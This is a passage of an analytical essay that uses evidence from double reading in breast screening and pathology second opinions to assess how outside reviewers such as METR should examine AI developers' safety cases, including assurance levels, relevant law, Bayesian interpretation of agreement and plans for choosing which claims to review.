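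The middle tier's publication terms are a good starting point for a contract. They remove the developer's veto, which it would be most tempted to use on the worst findings, and let the reviewer warn readers that a redaction has weakened the argument. Stronger terms would let someone other than the developer decide disputed redactions. As 春夏冬 points out, outsiders currently depend on the evaluator to tell them that something important is missing.

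METR is also among the outside assessors at OpenAI, where senior leaders decide on each training run after an internal review of its safety case. But an outsider embedded in a company does not necessarily review its safety cases, so a contract should specify whether the assessor receives the safety case itself and, if so, whether before or after the leaders decide.

### Assurance levels

These arrangements vary so much that the word "reviewed" conveys very little. To address this, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as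 the baseline for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's pilot would presumably belong near the bottom of this scale. METR itself reported that the pilot lasted ten weeks, relied heavily on Anthropic's written answers and included only one interview to check them. Employee-like access should allow a higher level, because an assessor who can look around a company's systems relies less on prepared answers. It still would not reach the top, because Anthropic controls the systems and the exclusions, and a company set on deception could exploit both.

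The levels measure how much an auditor can see and verify, not how many faults the auditor finds. Similarly, a double-reading programme could give its second readers perfect images and unlimited time and still not know their sensitivity. A level is therefore best treated as a minimum condition for a useful review.

### What the law requires

Most of the arrangements above are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic says includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. 春夏冬 notes that the industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each contract settles these questions separately.

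The European Union comes closer to requiring outside review. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the developer searched early enough and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations do this work, so the second exception could apply often.

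California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

Both texts are over a year old, and anyone relying on them should check for amendments. As adopted, neither requires an outsider to review the safety case as a whole. The European code calls for outside evaluation of the model. In screening, that is closer to taking a second set of images than to having a second reader judge the first reader's conclusion. An evaluator could run every test competently and never be asked whether the results support the developer's argument. Anthropic's February report failed on that question, and for now a commissioner who wants it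 answered must put it in the contract.

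## What a second reader adds, and what agreement is worth

METR has agreed with Anthropic five times, but this is harder to interpret because nobody has measured how often METR catches a bad safety case. By contrast, screening programmes have measured how often their readers catch cancers. Second readers find extra cancers, but far fewer than their overall sensitivity would suggest, because they tend to miss the same ones as the first reader. For the same reason, a second clear reading is weaker evidence that a patient has no cancer than that sensitivity would suggest.

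### Extra cancers and extra recalls

In Coolen and colleagues' study, two blinded radiologists read each of 99,013 Dutch screens. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13% and recalls by 21%. About one in five of the women recalled by the first readers had cancer, compared with fewer than one in seven of the additional women.

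Radiologists had to read about 1,200 mammograms a second time to find one extra cancer. The Dutch programme can afford this because a screening examination cost only €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that went on radiologists. The second readings therefore cost at most about €4,000 in radiologists' time per extra cancer, not counting the tests on recalled women. An outside review of a safety case takes months of expert work, so it needs to find faults far more often than once in 1,200 attempts.

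The English results differ because English centres use arbitration, whereas the Dutch region recalled every woman either reader picked out. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by a team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips, covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them. Recalling everyone either reader picked out would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme found.

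The English programme found more cancers and recalled fewer women than its first readers would have alone. The drop in recalls depended on arbitration, because second readers on their own only add recalls. A review process in which an outside reviewer can add objections, but nobody weeds out the weak ones, is more like the Dutch system than the English one.

Pooled results from older studies are similar. In the European Commission's evidence review, double reading with consensus or arbitration found 8% more cancers than single reading, or 37 more per 100,000 screens. Sensitivity was 83% with two readers and 75% with one, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely, and all three studies behind the sensitivity figures used film instead of digital images. Ten of the Commission's experts voted to call the benefit small, nine voted for moderate, and one abstained.

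The experts also thought that double reading helped most when the readers were less experienced. They noted that it increased recalls and false alarms when both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The Dutch and English readers all met that threshold, but their second readers still found additional cancers.

Small studies can easily miss a gain of this size. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women in a Spanish programme, where double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The 11 extra cancers are also a gain of 8%, but the study was too small for the difference in detection rates to be statistically significant. A study comparing a few dozen AI safety cases would be even more likely to miss an improvement from outside review.

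### Are the extra cancers the ones that matter?

The cancers that only the second English reader found were, on average, less dangerous. About 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), compared with 22% of the others. The invasive cancers among them averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 32% of these invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 25% of those the first readers found. Coolen and colleagues found a larger difference in grade among the Dutch cancers (59% against 40%), but no clear difference in size or spread.

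Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small. But some small, slow-growing cancers would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to treatment that does her no good. Taylor-Phillips's team warned that some of the extra cancers that second readers found might be of this kind.

Overdiagnosis from screening as a whole seems to be modest. *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme* (Dibden, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years. It estimated that screening led to 2–4% more breast cancer diagnoses, and that women who attended were about a third less likely to die of the disease. Today's more sensitive mammography may cause slightly more overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis could also be more common than average among the extra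 cancers that second readers find, since those cancers are smaller and of lower grade.

In the European Commission's review, double reading reduced interval cancers from about 220 to 172 per 100,000 screens, which is the best evidence that many of the extra cancers matter. If second readers found only harmless cancers, this number would hardly change, because a cancer that would never have caused symptoms is unlikely to turn up as an interval cancer. The Commission found no studies that measured the effect of double reading on deaths. The UK Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes an English project, approved in August 2018, to measure how adding a second reader changed interval cancers and overdiagnosis. The project's team does not appear to have published its results.

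Reviewers of safety cases can also find faults that would never have done any harm. Counting objections would reward them for this, which is a good reason to grade each objection by seriousness, as METR did in its pilot review. Small tumours are harder to see and usually less dangerous, but a fault in a safety case can be hard to spot and still be serious, because a single wrong assumption can invalidate the whole argument.

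### Readers miss the same cancers

The overlap between the two readers' misses also follows from the English counts that Cooper and colleagues published, though they did not calculate it themselves. In their study, 11,860 women had a cancer that was found at the screen or within the next three years. The first readers flagged 8,783 of these (74%) and the second readers flagged 9,343 (79%). The programme as a whole found 9,656 (81%).

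The first readers missed 3,077 cancers, and the second reading found 873 of them, or 28%. The second readers found 79% of cancers in general. At that rate, they would have caught about 2,400 of the missed cancers, and the programme would have found about 94% of all cancers. The share of missed cancers that the second reading found was almost the same with and without blinding, so copying cannot be the main reason it was low.

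Some of those cancers were not visible on the day. For *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms of 476 British women with interval cancers. They could see nothing in 41% of cases, even in hindsight. They could see the cancer in the other 59%, but in only 30% of all cases did it show at least minimal signs of malignancy, and in only 5% did it look suspicious. Applying these shares to Cooper and colleagues' 2,204 interval cancers changes the result a great deal:

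| Interval cancers counted as missed | Share of all cancers that reader 2 flagged | Share of reader 1's misses that reader 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 79% | 28% |
| Those visible in hindsight (59%) | 85% | 40% |
| Those with at least minimal signs (30%) | 91% | 57% |
| Those that looked suspicious (5%) | 96% | 89% |

The overlap nearly disappears in the last row, but that row overstates how well the second readers did, because it includes every faint cancer they happened to flag and leaves out the faint ones that both readers missed. The second and third rows are probably closer to the truth, although the reviews that Martiniussen and colleagues cite, in which 20–25% of interval cancers had been visible, would fall between the last two rows.

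Readers seem to miss the same cancers largely because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. A fault that leaves no trace in an AI safety case is like a cancer that does not show on the mammogram. A second reviewer who reads the same document will miss it too, however skilled and independent they are.

Another weakness of the English counts is that they credit a reader only with cancers that the programme went on to diagnose, so a cancer that the second reader flagged but arbitration dismissed counts as a miss. Danish data can show how much difference this makes. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) covers 54,808 women in and around Copenhagen, 578 of whom had cancer. The first readers missed 199 of the cancers, and double reading recovered 46 of those, or 23%. The second readers also flagged nine cancers that the programme then dismissed. Even if the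 first readers had missed all nine, counting them would raise the share only to 28%.

*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports an Oslo trial in which women had both ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis, which uses X-rays to image the breast in thin slices. Because women had both at the same screening, a cancer missed on the mammograms but found by tomosynthesis was known to have been present that day. Together the two methods found 230 women with cancer. One reader of the ordinary mammograms found 146 of them and another found 152, but between them they found only 175. The second reader added 29 of the 84 that the first missed, or 35%.

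| Programme | First reader | Second reader | Both, if their misses were unrelated | Both, in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 74% | 79% | 94% | 81% |
| Denmark | 66% | 62% | 87% | 72% |
| Oslo trial | 63% | 66% | 88% | 76% |

The programmes counted cancers in different ways, so the rows do not rank them. In all three, two readers together found a share of cancers about 12 to 15 percentage points lower than they would have if their misses had been unrelated. Double reading still misses many cancers. In a recent Swedish trial, standard double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*.

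The other 55 cancers in Oslo showed up only on tomosynthesis. A different kind of image therefore revealed nearly twice as many of the missed cancers as a second reader of the ordinary mammograms did. If safety cases are similar, a commissioner with a limited budget may learn more by paying an outsider to run a new test than by paying one to reread the developer's results.

### A formula for two readings

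A short formula describes all of these results. Let s1 be the first reader's sensitivity, and let c be the second reader's catch rate among the cancers that the first reader missed. If a flag from either reader counts as a find, then:

joint sensitivity = s1 + (1 − s1) × c

For the English readers, this gives 74% + 26% × 28%, or about 81%.

Suppose that a developer's internal assessor finds 60% of the serious faults in its safety cases, and that an outside reviewer working alone would also find 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer catches 60% of what the assessor missed, and together they find 84%. If they tend to miss the same faults, so that the reviewer catches only 30% of what the assessor missed, together they find 72%. The second review then adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

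*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule that when two tests agree more often than chance would produce, the second is less sensitive among patients whom the first cleared. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out that researchers commonly assume tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics. Manufacturers typically do not report how far their tests depend on one another.

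Overall sensitivity is very little help in estimating c. Suppose there are 100 faults, and the assessor and the reviewer each find 60. The reviewer adds nothing if both find the same 60, but together they find every fault if the reviewer's 60 include the 40 that the assessor missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the second case negative correlation, and it is the best outcome for a commissioner. The paper measures the relationship with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two tests' results are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Phi is 0.5 in the example where c is 30%, and about 0.7 for the raw English counts.

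Commissioners should therefore choose a reviewer for c, the share of the developer's missed faults that the reviewer would find, rather than for overall sensitivity. A reviewer who would find 50% of all faults and 50% of those the developer missed is more useful than one who would find 70% of all faults but only 30% of those the developer missed. Unfortunately, a reviewer's reputation mostly reflects overall sensitivity.

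The formula also assumes that first readers work just as carefully when they know a second reader will follow. Neither the Dutch nor the English data can confirm this, because every first reader knew that somebody else would check the images. Both research teams warned that a reader working alone might behave differently. If the internal assessor's sensitivity fell from 60% to 43% because an outsider would be checking, and c stayed at 30%, the two together would find only 60%, the same as the internal assessor would have found working alone.

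Expecting an outside review could also make the assessor more careful, as it seems to have done when Anthropic's staff prepared material for METR. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by comparing what its own assessors find when they expect an outside review and when they don't.

### High agreement can mean very little

The agreement rate that developers and reviewers may be tempted to report is a poor guide, as Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) show in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*. They analysed 401,682 English screens in which the second reader was blinded, and found that the two readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screen and 97.2% of women who had been screened before.

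Most of that agreement concerns healthy women whose images look normal to almost any reader. At the later screens, the first readers recalled 3.9% of women and the second readers 3.6%. If both had picked women at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 93% of the time. The readers disagreed on 54% of the 16,208 women whom at least one of them wanted to recall.

Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. It is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 (or 100, on Quinn and colleagues' scale) when they always agree. But kappa depends heavily on how common recalls are. At the later screens, the readers agreed on 90% of the women with cancer and 97% of those without, yet kappa was 80 for the first group and only 51 for the second. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and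 recommend measures that depend less on the recall rate.

None of these measures shows whether the readers were right. Two readers who both clear a woman with cancer count as agreeing. This happened for 2,925 women in this data, although many of their cancers were found only at the next screen and may not have been visible earlier. Similarly, if most safety cases are sound, a developer and an outside reviewer will agree most of the time even if the reviewer is careless. Their agreement rate on unsound cases would be far more informative.

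### What a concurrence is worth

A reviewer's agreement should lower the probability that a safety case is unsound, meaning that it has a fault serious enough to change its conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. Nobody knows the true rates for AI, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 safety cases are unsound, and that the first reviewer passes 40% of the unsound cases and 95% of the sound ones. Then 40 unsound cases and 855 sound ones pass. Of these 895 cases, 4.5% are unsound, down from 10% before the review.

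A second reviewer now looks at those 895 cases. An independent reviewer passes 40% of the remaining unsound cases, the same rate as the first reviewer. A reviewer whose errors overlap with the first reviewer's passes 70% of them, because most of the faults the first reviewer missed are of a kind this one misses too. Both the independent and the overlapping reviewer pass 95% of the sound cases. An automatic reviewer passes every case.

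| Second reviewer | Unsound cases passed | Sound cases passed | Chance that a passed case is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Independent | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Overlapping errors | 28 | 812 | 3.3% |
| Automatic | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

All three reviewers would give a passed case the same verdict, so a board that read only the verdict could not tell them apart. A reviewer who concurs has found no problem in that case. The value of the review depends on how likely the reviewer would have been to dissent if the case had been unsound.

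Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer's agreement multiplies the odds that a case is unsound by the chance that the reviewer would pass an unsound case, divided by the chance that the reviewer would pass a sound one. For the independent reviewer, this ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, so agreement cuts the odds by more than half. For the reviewer with overlapping errors, the ratio is 0.74. For the automatic reviewer, it is 1, so agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

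A harsh reviewer is not necessarily a good one. Someone who rejects 60% of sound safety cases and 60% of unsound ones also has a ratio of 1, so their approval gives no information about whether a case is sound.

The value of a second approval also depends on how many safety cases are unsound to begin with. If half were unsound instead of a tenth, about 30% of those that passed the first review would be unsound. A second reviewer's approval would reduce this to about 15% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, and to about 24% if they overlapped. Two approvals that would be reassuring in a mature industry could therefore leave a serious risk in an immature one. AI developers have been writing safety cases for only a few years, so a commissioner should be wary of starting from an optimistic figure.

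A board learns much more from a dissent than from a concurrence. In the example with a tenth of cases unsound, the independent reviewer would object to 24 of the 40 remaining unsound cases and to about 43 of the sound ones. An objection would therefore raise the chance that a case was unsound from 4.5% to 36%, or to 22% if the two reviewers' errors overlapped. Most objections would still be wrong, and a board might grow tired of them, but a case that drew one would be roughly five to eight times as likely to be unsound as the average case that had passed the first review.

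Quinn and colleagues' counts show the same effect with real readers. About 1.7% of the women had a cancer found at the screen, before the next one, or at the next one. The figure was 0.88% among women the first reader had cleared and 0.78% among those both readers had cleared. The first clear reading roughly halved a woman's risk, and a second reading would have roughly halved it again, to about 0.4%, if its misses had been unrelated to the first reader's. In practice, the second clear reading reduced the remaining risk by only about a ninth. This somewhat understates the second readers' contribution, because the counts include cancers found three years later that nobody could have seen at the time.

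METR's five agreements with Anthropic are similarly weak evidence of careful review. A reviewer who always agrees would have agreed all five times. If all five conclusions were correct, a careful reviewer who passes 95% of sound cases would have had about a 77% chance of doing the same, so the verdicts alone barely distinguish the two.

METR's written objections are better evidence. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, which a reviewer who agreed automatically would never have done. That objection shows that METR is willing to dissent, but not how often it would catch a serious fault that Anthropic had missed. A commissioner can get a little more information with almost no effort by asking the reviewer to write down, before starting, which findings would lead them to dissent. If the reviewer can't name any, their agreement will be worth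 very little.

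## Deciding which cases or claims get a second review

Breast screening programmes can give every mammogram a second reader because each reading takes little time. Most of medicine doesn't have the staff time to do this. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) cites a study in which double reading a third of all scans took an estimated 20–25% of working hours in the departments concerned. Hospitals therefore tend to choose which patients get a second reading.

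An outside reviewer of a safety case has the same problem, because the case may depend on dozens of claims and checking one properly can take days.

### Every biopsy, or only some

The most direct comparison between reviewing everything and reviewing a selection comes from breast biopsies. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation of breast histopathology* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used diagnoses from 115 pathologists in eight American states. Each pathologist worked alone on 60 biopsies from a set of 240, with one slide per biopsy, and classified each as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or invasive cancer. The study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the one that three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on.

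The pathologists chose the wrong category 24.7% of the time. They were wrong about only 3.9% of the invasive cancers but 52.2% of the atypia cases.

Nobody gave a real second opinion in this study. The researchers simulated them by combining the diagnoses of every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they differed, the third pathologist's diagnosis settled it, and if all three differed, the middle one counted. The researchers then varied the rule for which biopsies got a second opinion:

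| Biopsies that get a second opinion | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those the first pathologist called invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |

The rule that helped least was to get a second opinion on diagnoses of invasive cancer, and the small improvement could have been chance. Invasive cancer is the most serious diagnosis, but it is also the one pathologists most often get right, so a second pathologist has little to correct. About two-thirds of American laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies include a similar rule for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Elmore and colleagues add that such checks may still be worthwhile, given what a mistake would mean for the patient.

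Every claim that a safety case depends on matters, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on the ones most likely to be wrong. A commissioner copying the medical policy could easily send the reviewer to the claims with the most frightening consequences instead.

The pathologists' own doubts were a much better way to choose biopsies for a second opinion. Getting one only when the first pathologist wanted it or a policy required it gave more than four-fifths of the improvement from reviewing every biopsy. The pathologists were wrong on 37% of the biopsies for which they wanted a second opinion and 18% of the others. But they wanted one for only about a third of the biopsies, so nearly half of all their mistakes were in the others. Second opinions reduced mistakes in that group too, though by less.

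The simulation probably overstates the benefit of second opinions a little. The second pathologist never knew the first diagnosis, though in practice they often would. The test set also had a far higher share of difficult biopsies than pathologists normally see. And the diagnosis counted as correct was itself the opinion of three experts, who had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies before discussing them.

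Reviewing everything can also achieve very little. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* found that getting a second opinion on every skin biopsy of a mole or melanoma reduced the misclassified share only from 47.9% to 44.8%. All of the improvement came from correcting diagnoses that were too severe, while the rate of diagnoses that were too mild stayed at about 42%. Reviewing more biopsies cannot fix errors that most pathologists share. If most of them underrate the same biopsy, the second will usually confirm the first one's mistake, and when the first two disagree, the third will usually side with the one who is wrong.

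### Why a high rate of changed diagnoses can mislead

Second-opinion programmes often report how many diagnoses they changed. Mayo Clinic, for example, announced in a press release that as many as 88% of patients who came for a second opinion received a new or refined diagnosis. The study behind this figure, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), covered 286 patients whom primary care staff had referred to the clinic in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%.

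Three-quarters of the 88% were refinements, which referrals are meant to produce. A primary care doctor who writes "abdominal pain, cause unknown" and sends the patient to a specialist has not made a mistake.

Even the 21% is not an error rate for primary care, because doctors mostly refer the patients who puzzle them. Suppose 50 of a practice's 1,000 patients have the wrong diagnosis. The doctors refer the 100 hardest cases, which include 20 of the 50. The specialists correct all 20 and report that they changed a fifth of the diagnoses. The other 30 misdiagnosed patients are among the 900 who weren't referred. James Naessens, who led the Mayo Clinic research, was troubled by the patients who are never referred, but he couldn't count the misdiagnoses among them by studying referrals.

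Norwegian radiologists select cases in a similar way, often asking a colleague to read a scan again before they finish the report. *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* (2016) examined 1,071 CT scans (detailed images built from many X-rays) that were read twice in this way, all of surgical patients at five public hospitals. Experienced surgeons compared the reports from before and after the second reading and judged that 146 (14%) had changed in a clinically important way. Three of these changes required immediate action, 35 implied a different treatment and 108 called for further tests. About four in five of the 146 changes made the findings more serious.

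These second readings were useful. But the first radiologist had chosen which scans to share, so the 14% is weak evidence about the scans that no colleague saw. The surgeons also judged how much each change mattered but did not test whether it was correct.

Many studies have this last weakness. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading outside screening and found that the rate of significant disagreement ranged from 0.4% to 22%. They attributed this range mostly to differences in setting. When the second reader specialized in the part of the body being examined, the reports nearly always changed a great deal. But the specialist's opinion was also the standard for judging the first report, so every change counted as a correction, even if the specialist was wrong.

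There is some better evidence that specialists improve on the first reading. In two of the studies that Geijer and Geijer list, one of brain and spine scans and one of children's scans, researchers could check some of the disagreements against a final diagnosis. The second reading was more accurate in 84% and 90% of those cases. That is a strong result, but it covers only scans that somebody had sent to a specialist.

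A correct change may also make no difference to the patient. In one study of CT scans for abdominal and pelvic injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the first readings, but the disagreements changed care for only 2.3% of patients. For breast imaging, *Can Pre-biopsy Second-Look Breast Ultrasound Affect Clinical Management?* cites studies in which second reviews disagreed with the first reviews in 16–57% of patients and changed what doctors did for 7–27%.

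*Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* reports what happened after readers disagreed. Specialists gave second opinions on the ultrasound scans of 400 patients, most of whom already had a diagnosis of breast cancer, and disagreed with the first reading in 108 (27%). Repeat scans led to 27 recommendations for biopsy, and nine of those biopsies found cancer. Finding nine cancers among 400 patients is valuable, and the result is convincing because a biopsy does not depend on either reader's opinion, but there were about 12 disagreements for every cancer found.

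Suppose an AI safety reviewer advertises that it found serious problems with 40% of the claims it examined. A commissioner should ask who chose those claims, who decided that the objections were right, and how many of the objections changed a decision about the model. Without those answers, the commissioner can't tell whether the reviewer is excellent or was given the worst claims and judged its own objections.

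### Letting a risk score choose

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI software, rather than the readers, decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

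*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
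|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase, and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). So screening with AI was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but the trial did not show that it was better.

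The higher sensitivity may not all be a benefit, because finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms also raises sensitivity. The published rates work out at about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93), while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Roughly two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Hernström and colleagues give reasons for optimism, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase. In a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also thinks this points to a real benefit.

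MASAI, often described as a trial of selective double reading, tested two changes at once. The software helped decide which mammograms got a second reader, and it also showed the radiologists its score for every mammogram and marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more. The radiologists were told to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist who reads alone with this help has something like a second reader. The trial therefore supports the two changes together, but it cannot show that one radiologist without this help is enough for nine out of ten mammograms.

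The software was also much better at picking out cancers that radiologists find than cancers that they miss. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version, in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, compared with 45% of the interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a similar gap (92.7% and 40.0%). It also calculates that if radiologists stopped reading mammograms with scores of 5 or lower, they would have about half as many to read and would lose only 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. However, 24.3% of the interval cancers were in women whose mammograms had scored 5 or lower. Some of those tumours were not yet visible, so no selection could have caught them all. But a second reader is there to find what the first one misses, and a score can pick out most of the cancers found at screening without helping much with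 that.

For now, a similar risk score for the claims in a safety case would be an expert's guess. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software used in MASAI, trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including marked images of more than 10,000 cancers. Some of those marks were on earlier mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. Nobody has a comparable collection of safety-case claims that turned out to be false. An expert's score could help a reviewer decide where to start, but it would be a poor reason to leave a claim unread. Even in MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

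### Fifty claims and 80 reviewer-days

Suppose that a safety case's conclusion depends on 50 claims, five of which have serious faults. A commissioner can pay for 80 reviewer-days, about as much time as the outside team spent on Google DeepMind's case. The developer's staff have already read the case carefully, so a day or two of further reading per claim would reveal only one of the five faults. To find each of the other four, a reviewer would have to spend about five days on the claim, for example by going back to the raw test results or running a new test. All of these numbers are invented.

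The commissioner considers three plans:

- **Thin review.** The reviewer spends 1.6 days on each of the 50 claims.
- **Developer's list.** The developer marks the ten claims it considers weakest, and the reviewer spends eight days on each.
- **Reviewer's choice and a random sample.** The reviewer reads the whole case for five days and picks ten claims. They draw five more at random from the other 40, and then spend five days on each of the 15.

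| Plan | Faults found, out of five |
|---|---|
| Thin review | 1 |
| Developer's list, if the developer knows its weak points and admits them | 3 |
| Developer's list, if the developer is overconfident or wants an easy review | 0 |
| Reviewer's choice and random sample, if the reviewer chooses well | 2.4 on average |
| Reviewer's choice and random sample, if the reviewer chooses no better than chance | 1.5 on average |

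A reviewer who chooses well includes two of the five faulty claims in the ten they pick. Five random draws from the other 40 claims will find about 0.4 of the remaining three on average. A reviewer who picks no better than chance examines 15 of the 50 claims in depth, and so finds 30% of the faults on average.

The thin review misses all four hidden faults, though the reviewer could truthfully report having examined every claim. The number of faults it finds depends heavily on how good the internal review was. If the developer's staff had been careless and left four of the five faults visible to any close reader, the thin review would find those four, more than the other plans would. It therefore suits an early draft or a developer whose internal review is weak.

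Reading everything can also reveal faults in how the claims fit together, an advantage the table leaves out. METR raised a fault of this kind when it objected that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A reviewer who saw only ten claims could easily miss such a gap, so the third plan sets aside five days for reading the whole case.

The developer's list gives either the best result or the worst, depending on the developer, and the commissioner can't tell which kind of developer they are dealing with. If the reviewer spends 80 days on ten claims and finds no problems, the case may be sound, or the developer may have listed ten claims it knew it could defend. The review can't show which, because nobody examined the other 40 claims in depth.

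An honest developer can also leave weak claims off its list. The pathologists made nearly half of their mistakes on biopsies for which they wanted no help, and they had nothing to gain by hiding their doubts. Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR about training pressure is probably an example, because a company that believed the pressure was negligible would be unlikely to list that claim among its ten weakest.

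However, developers know a great deal about where their evidence is thin. The best result in the table came from a frank developer, and the pathologists' doubts led to most of the available improvement. The developer's list is useful as long as it does not decide the selection by itself.

### What a random sample can and cannot do

Only the random claims are selected without relying on anyone's judgement. The reviewer picks ten claims based on what they think usually goes wrong, so those ten will probably not include a claim with an unfamiliar kind of fault.

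Five claims drawn at random from the 40 unchosen ones are far too few to show that the other 35 are sound. Even if 17 of the 40 were faulty, a random five would include none of them about one time in 20. A commissioner therefore shouldn't accept "a random sample found no further problems" as reassurance about the other 35.

The sample becomes more informative as reviews accumulate. If ten similar safety cases yielded 50 random claims and all were sound, fewer than 6% of the claims that reviewers had passed over would probably be faulty. Reviewers can make this estimate only if they draw the claims at random from the start and keep count.

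A random draw also affects the developer's behaviour before the review begins. A developer that knows only its ten listed claims will get close attention has little reason to improve the other 40, but if any claim might be drawn, it has to be ready to defend all of them. This works only if the developer hands over the finished case before somebody else makes the draw.

### Choosing the ten

The reviewer could begin by asking the developer to list its weakest claims, with a sentence on why each is a worry. The reviewer then makes their own selection, which may include some of the developer's claims, and afterwards can compare how often the listed claims and the random ones had faults. The pathologists were about twice as likely to be wrong about biopsies they wanted help with as about the rest. If faults are no more common among the listed claims than among the random ones, the developer either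 does not know its own weak points or is not admitting to them. One review would give only a hint of this, but several reviews of the same developer could make it fairly clear.

The CT studies can help reviewers choose the claims they pick themselves. *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT* found that important changes were more common in urgent scans and less common when the first reader specialised in the abdomen. It recommends that second readers concentrate on urgent cases and on radiologists working outside their specialty. The nearest equivalents in a safety case are claims that were rushed to meet a release date and claims by staff writing outside their own field, such as claims about biological weapons written by machine-learning engineers. A reviewer can identify both by asking who wrote each claim and when.

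Claims that share evidence also deserve attention. If eight claims depend on the same test, one thorough review of that test checks part of each claim and takes far less work than examining all eight separately.

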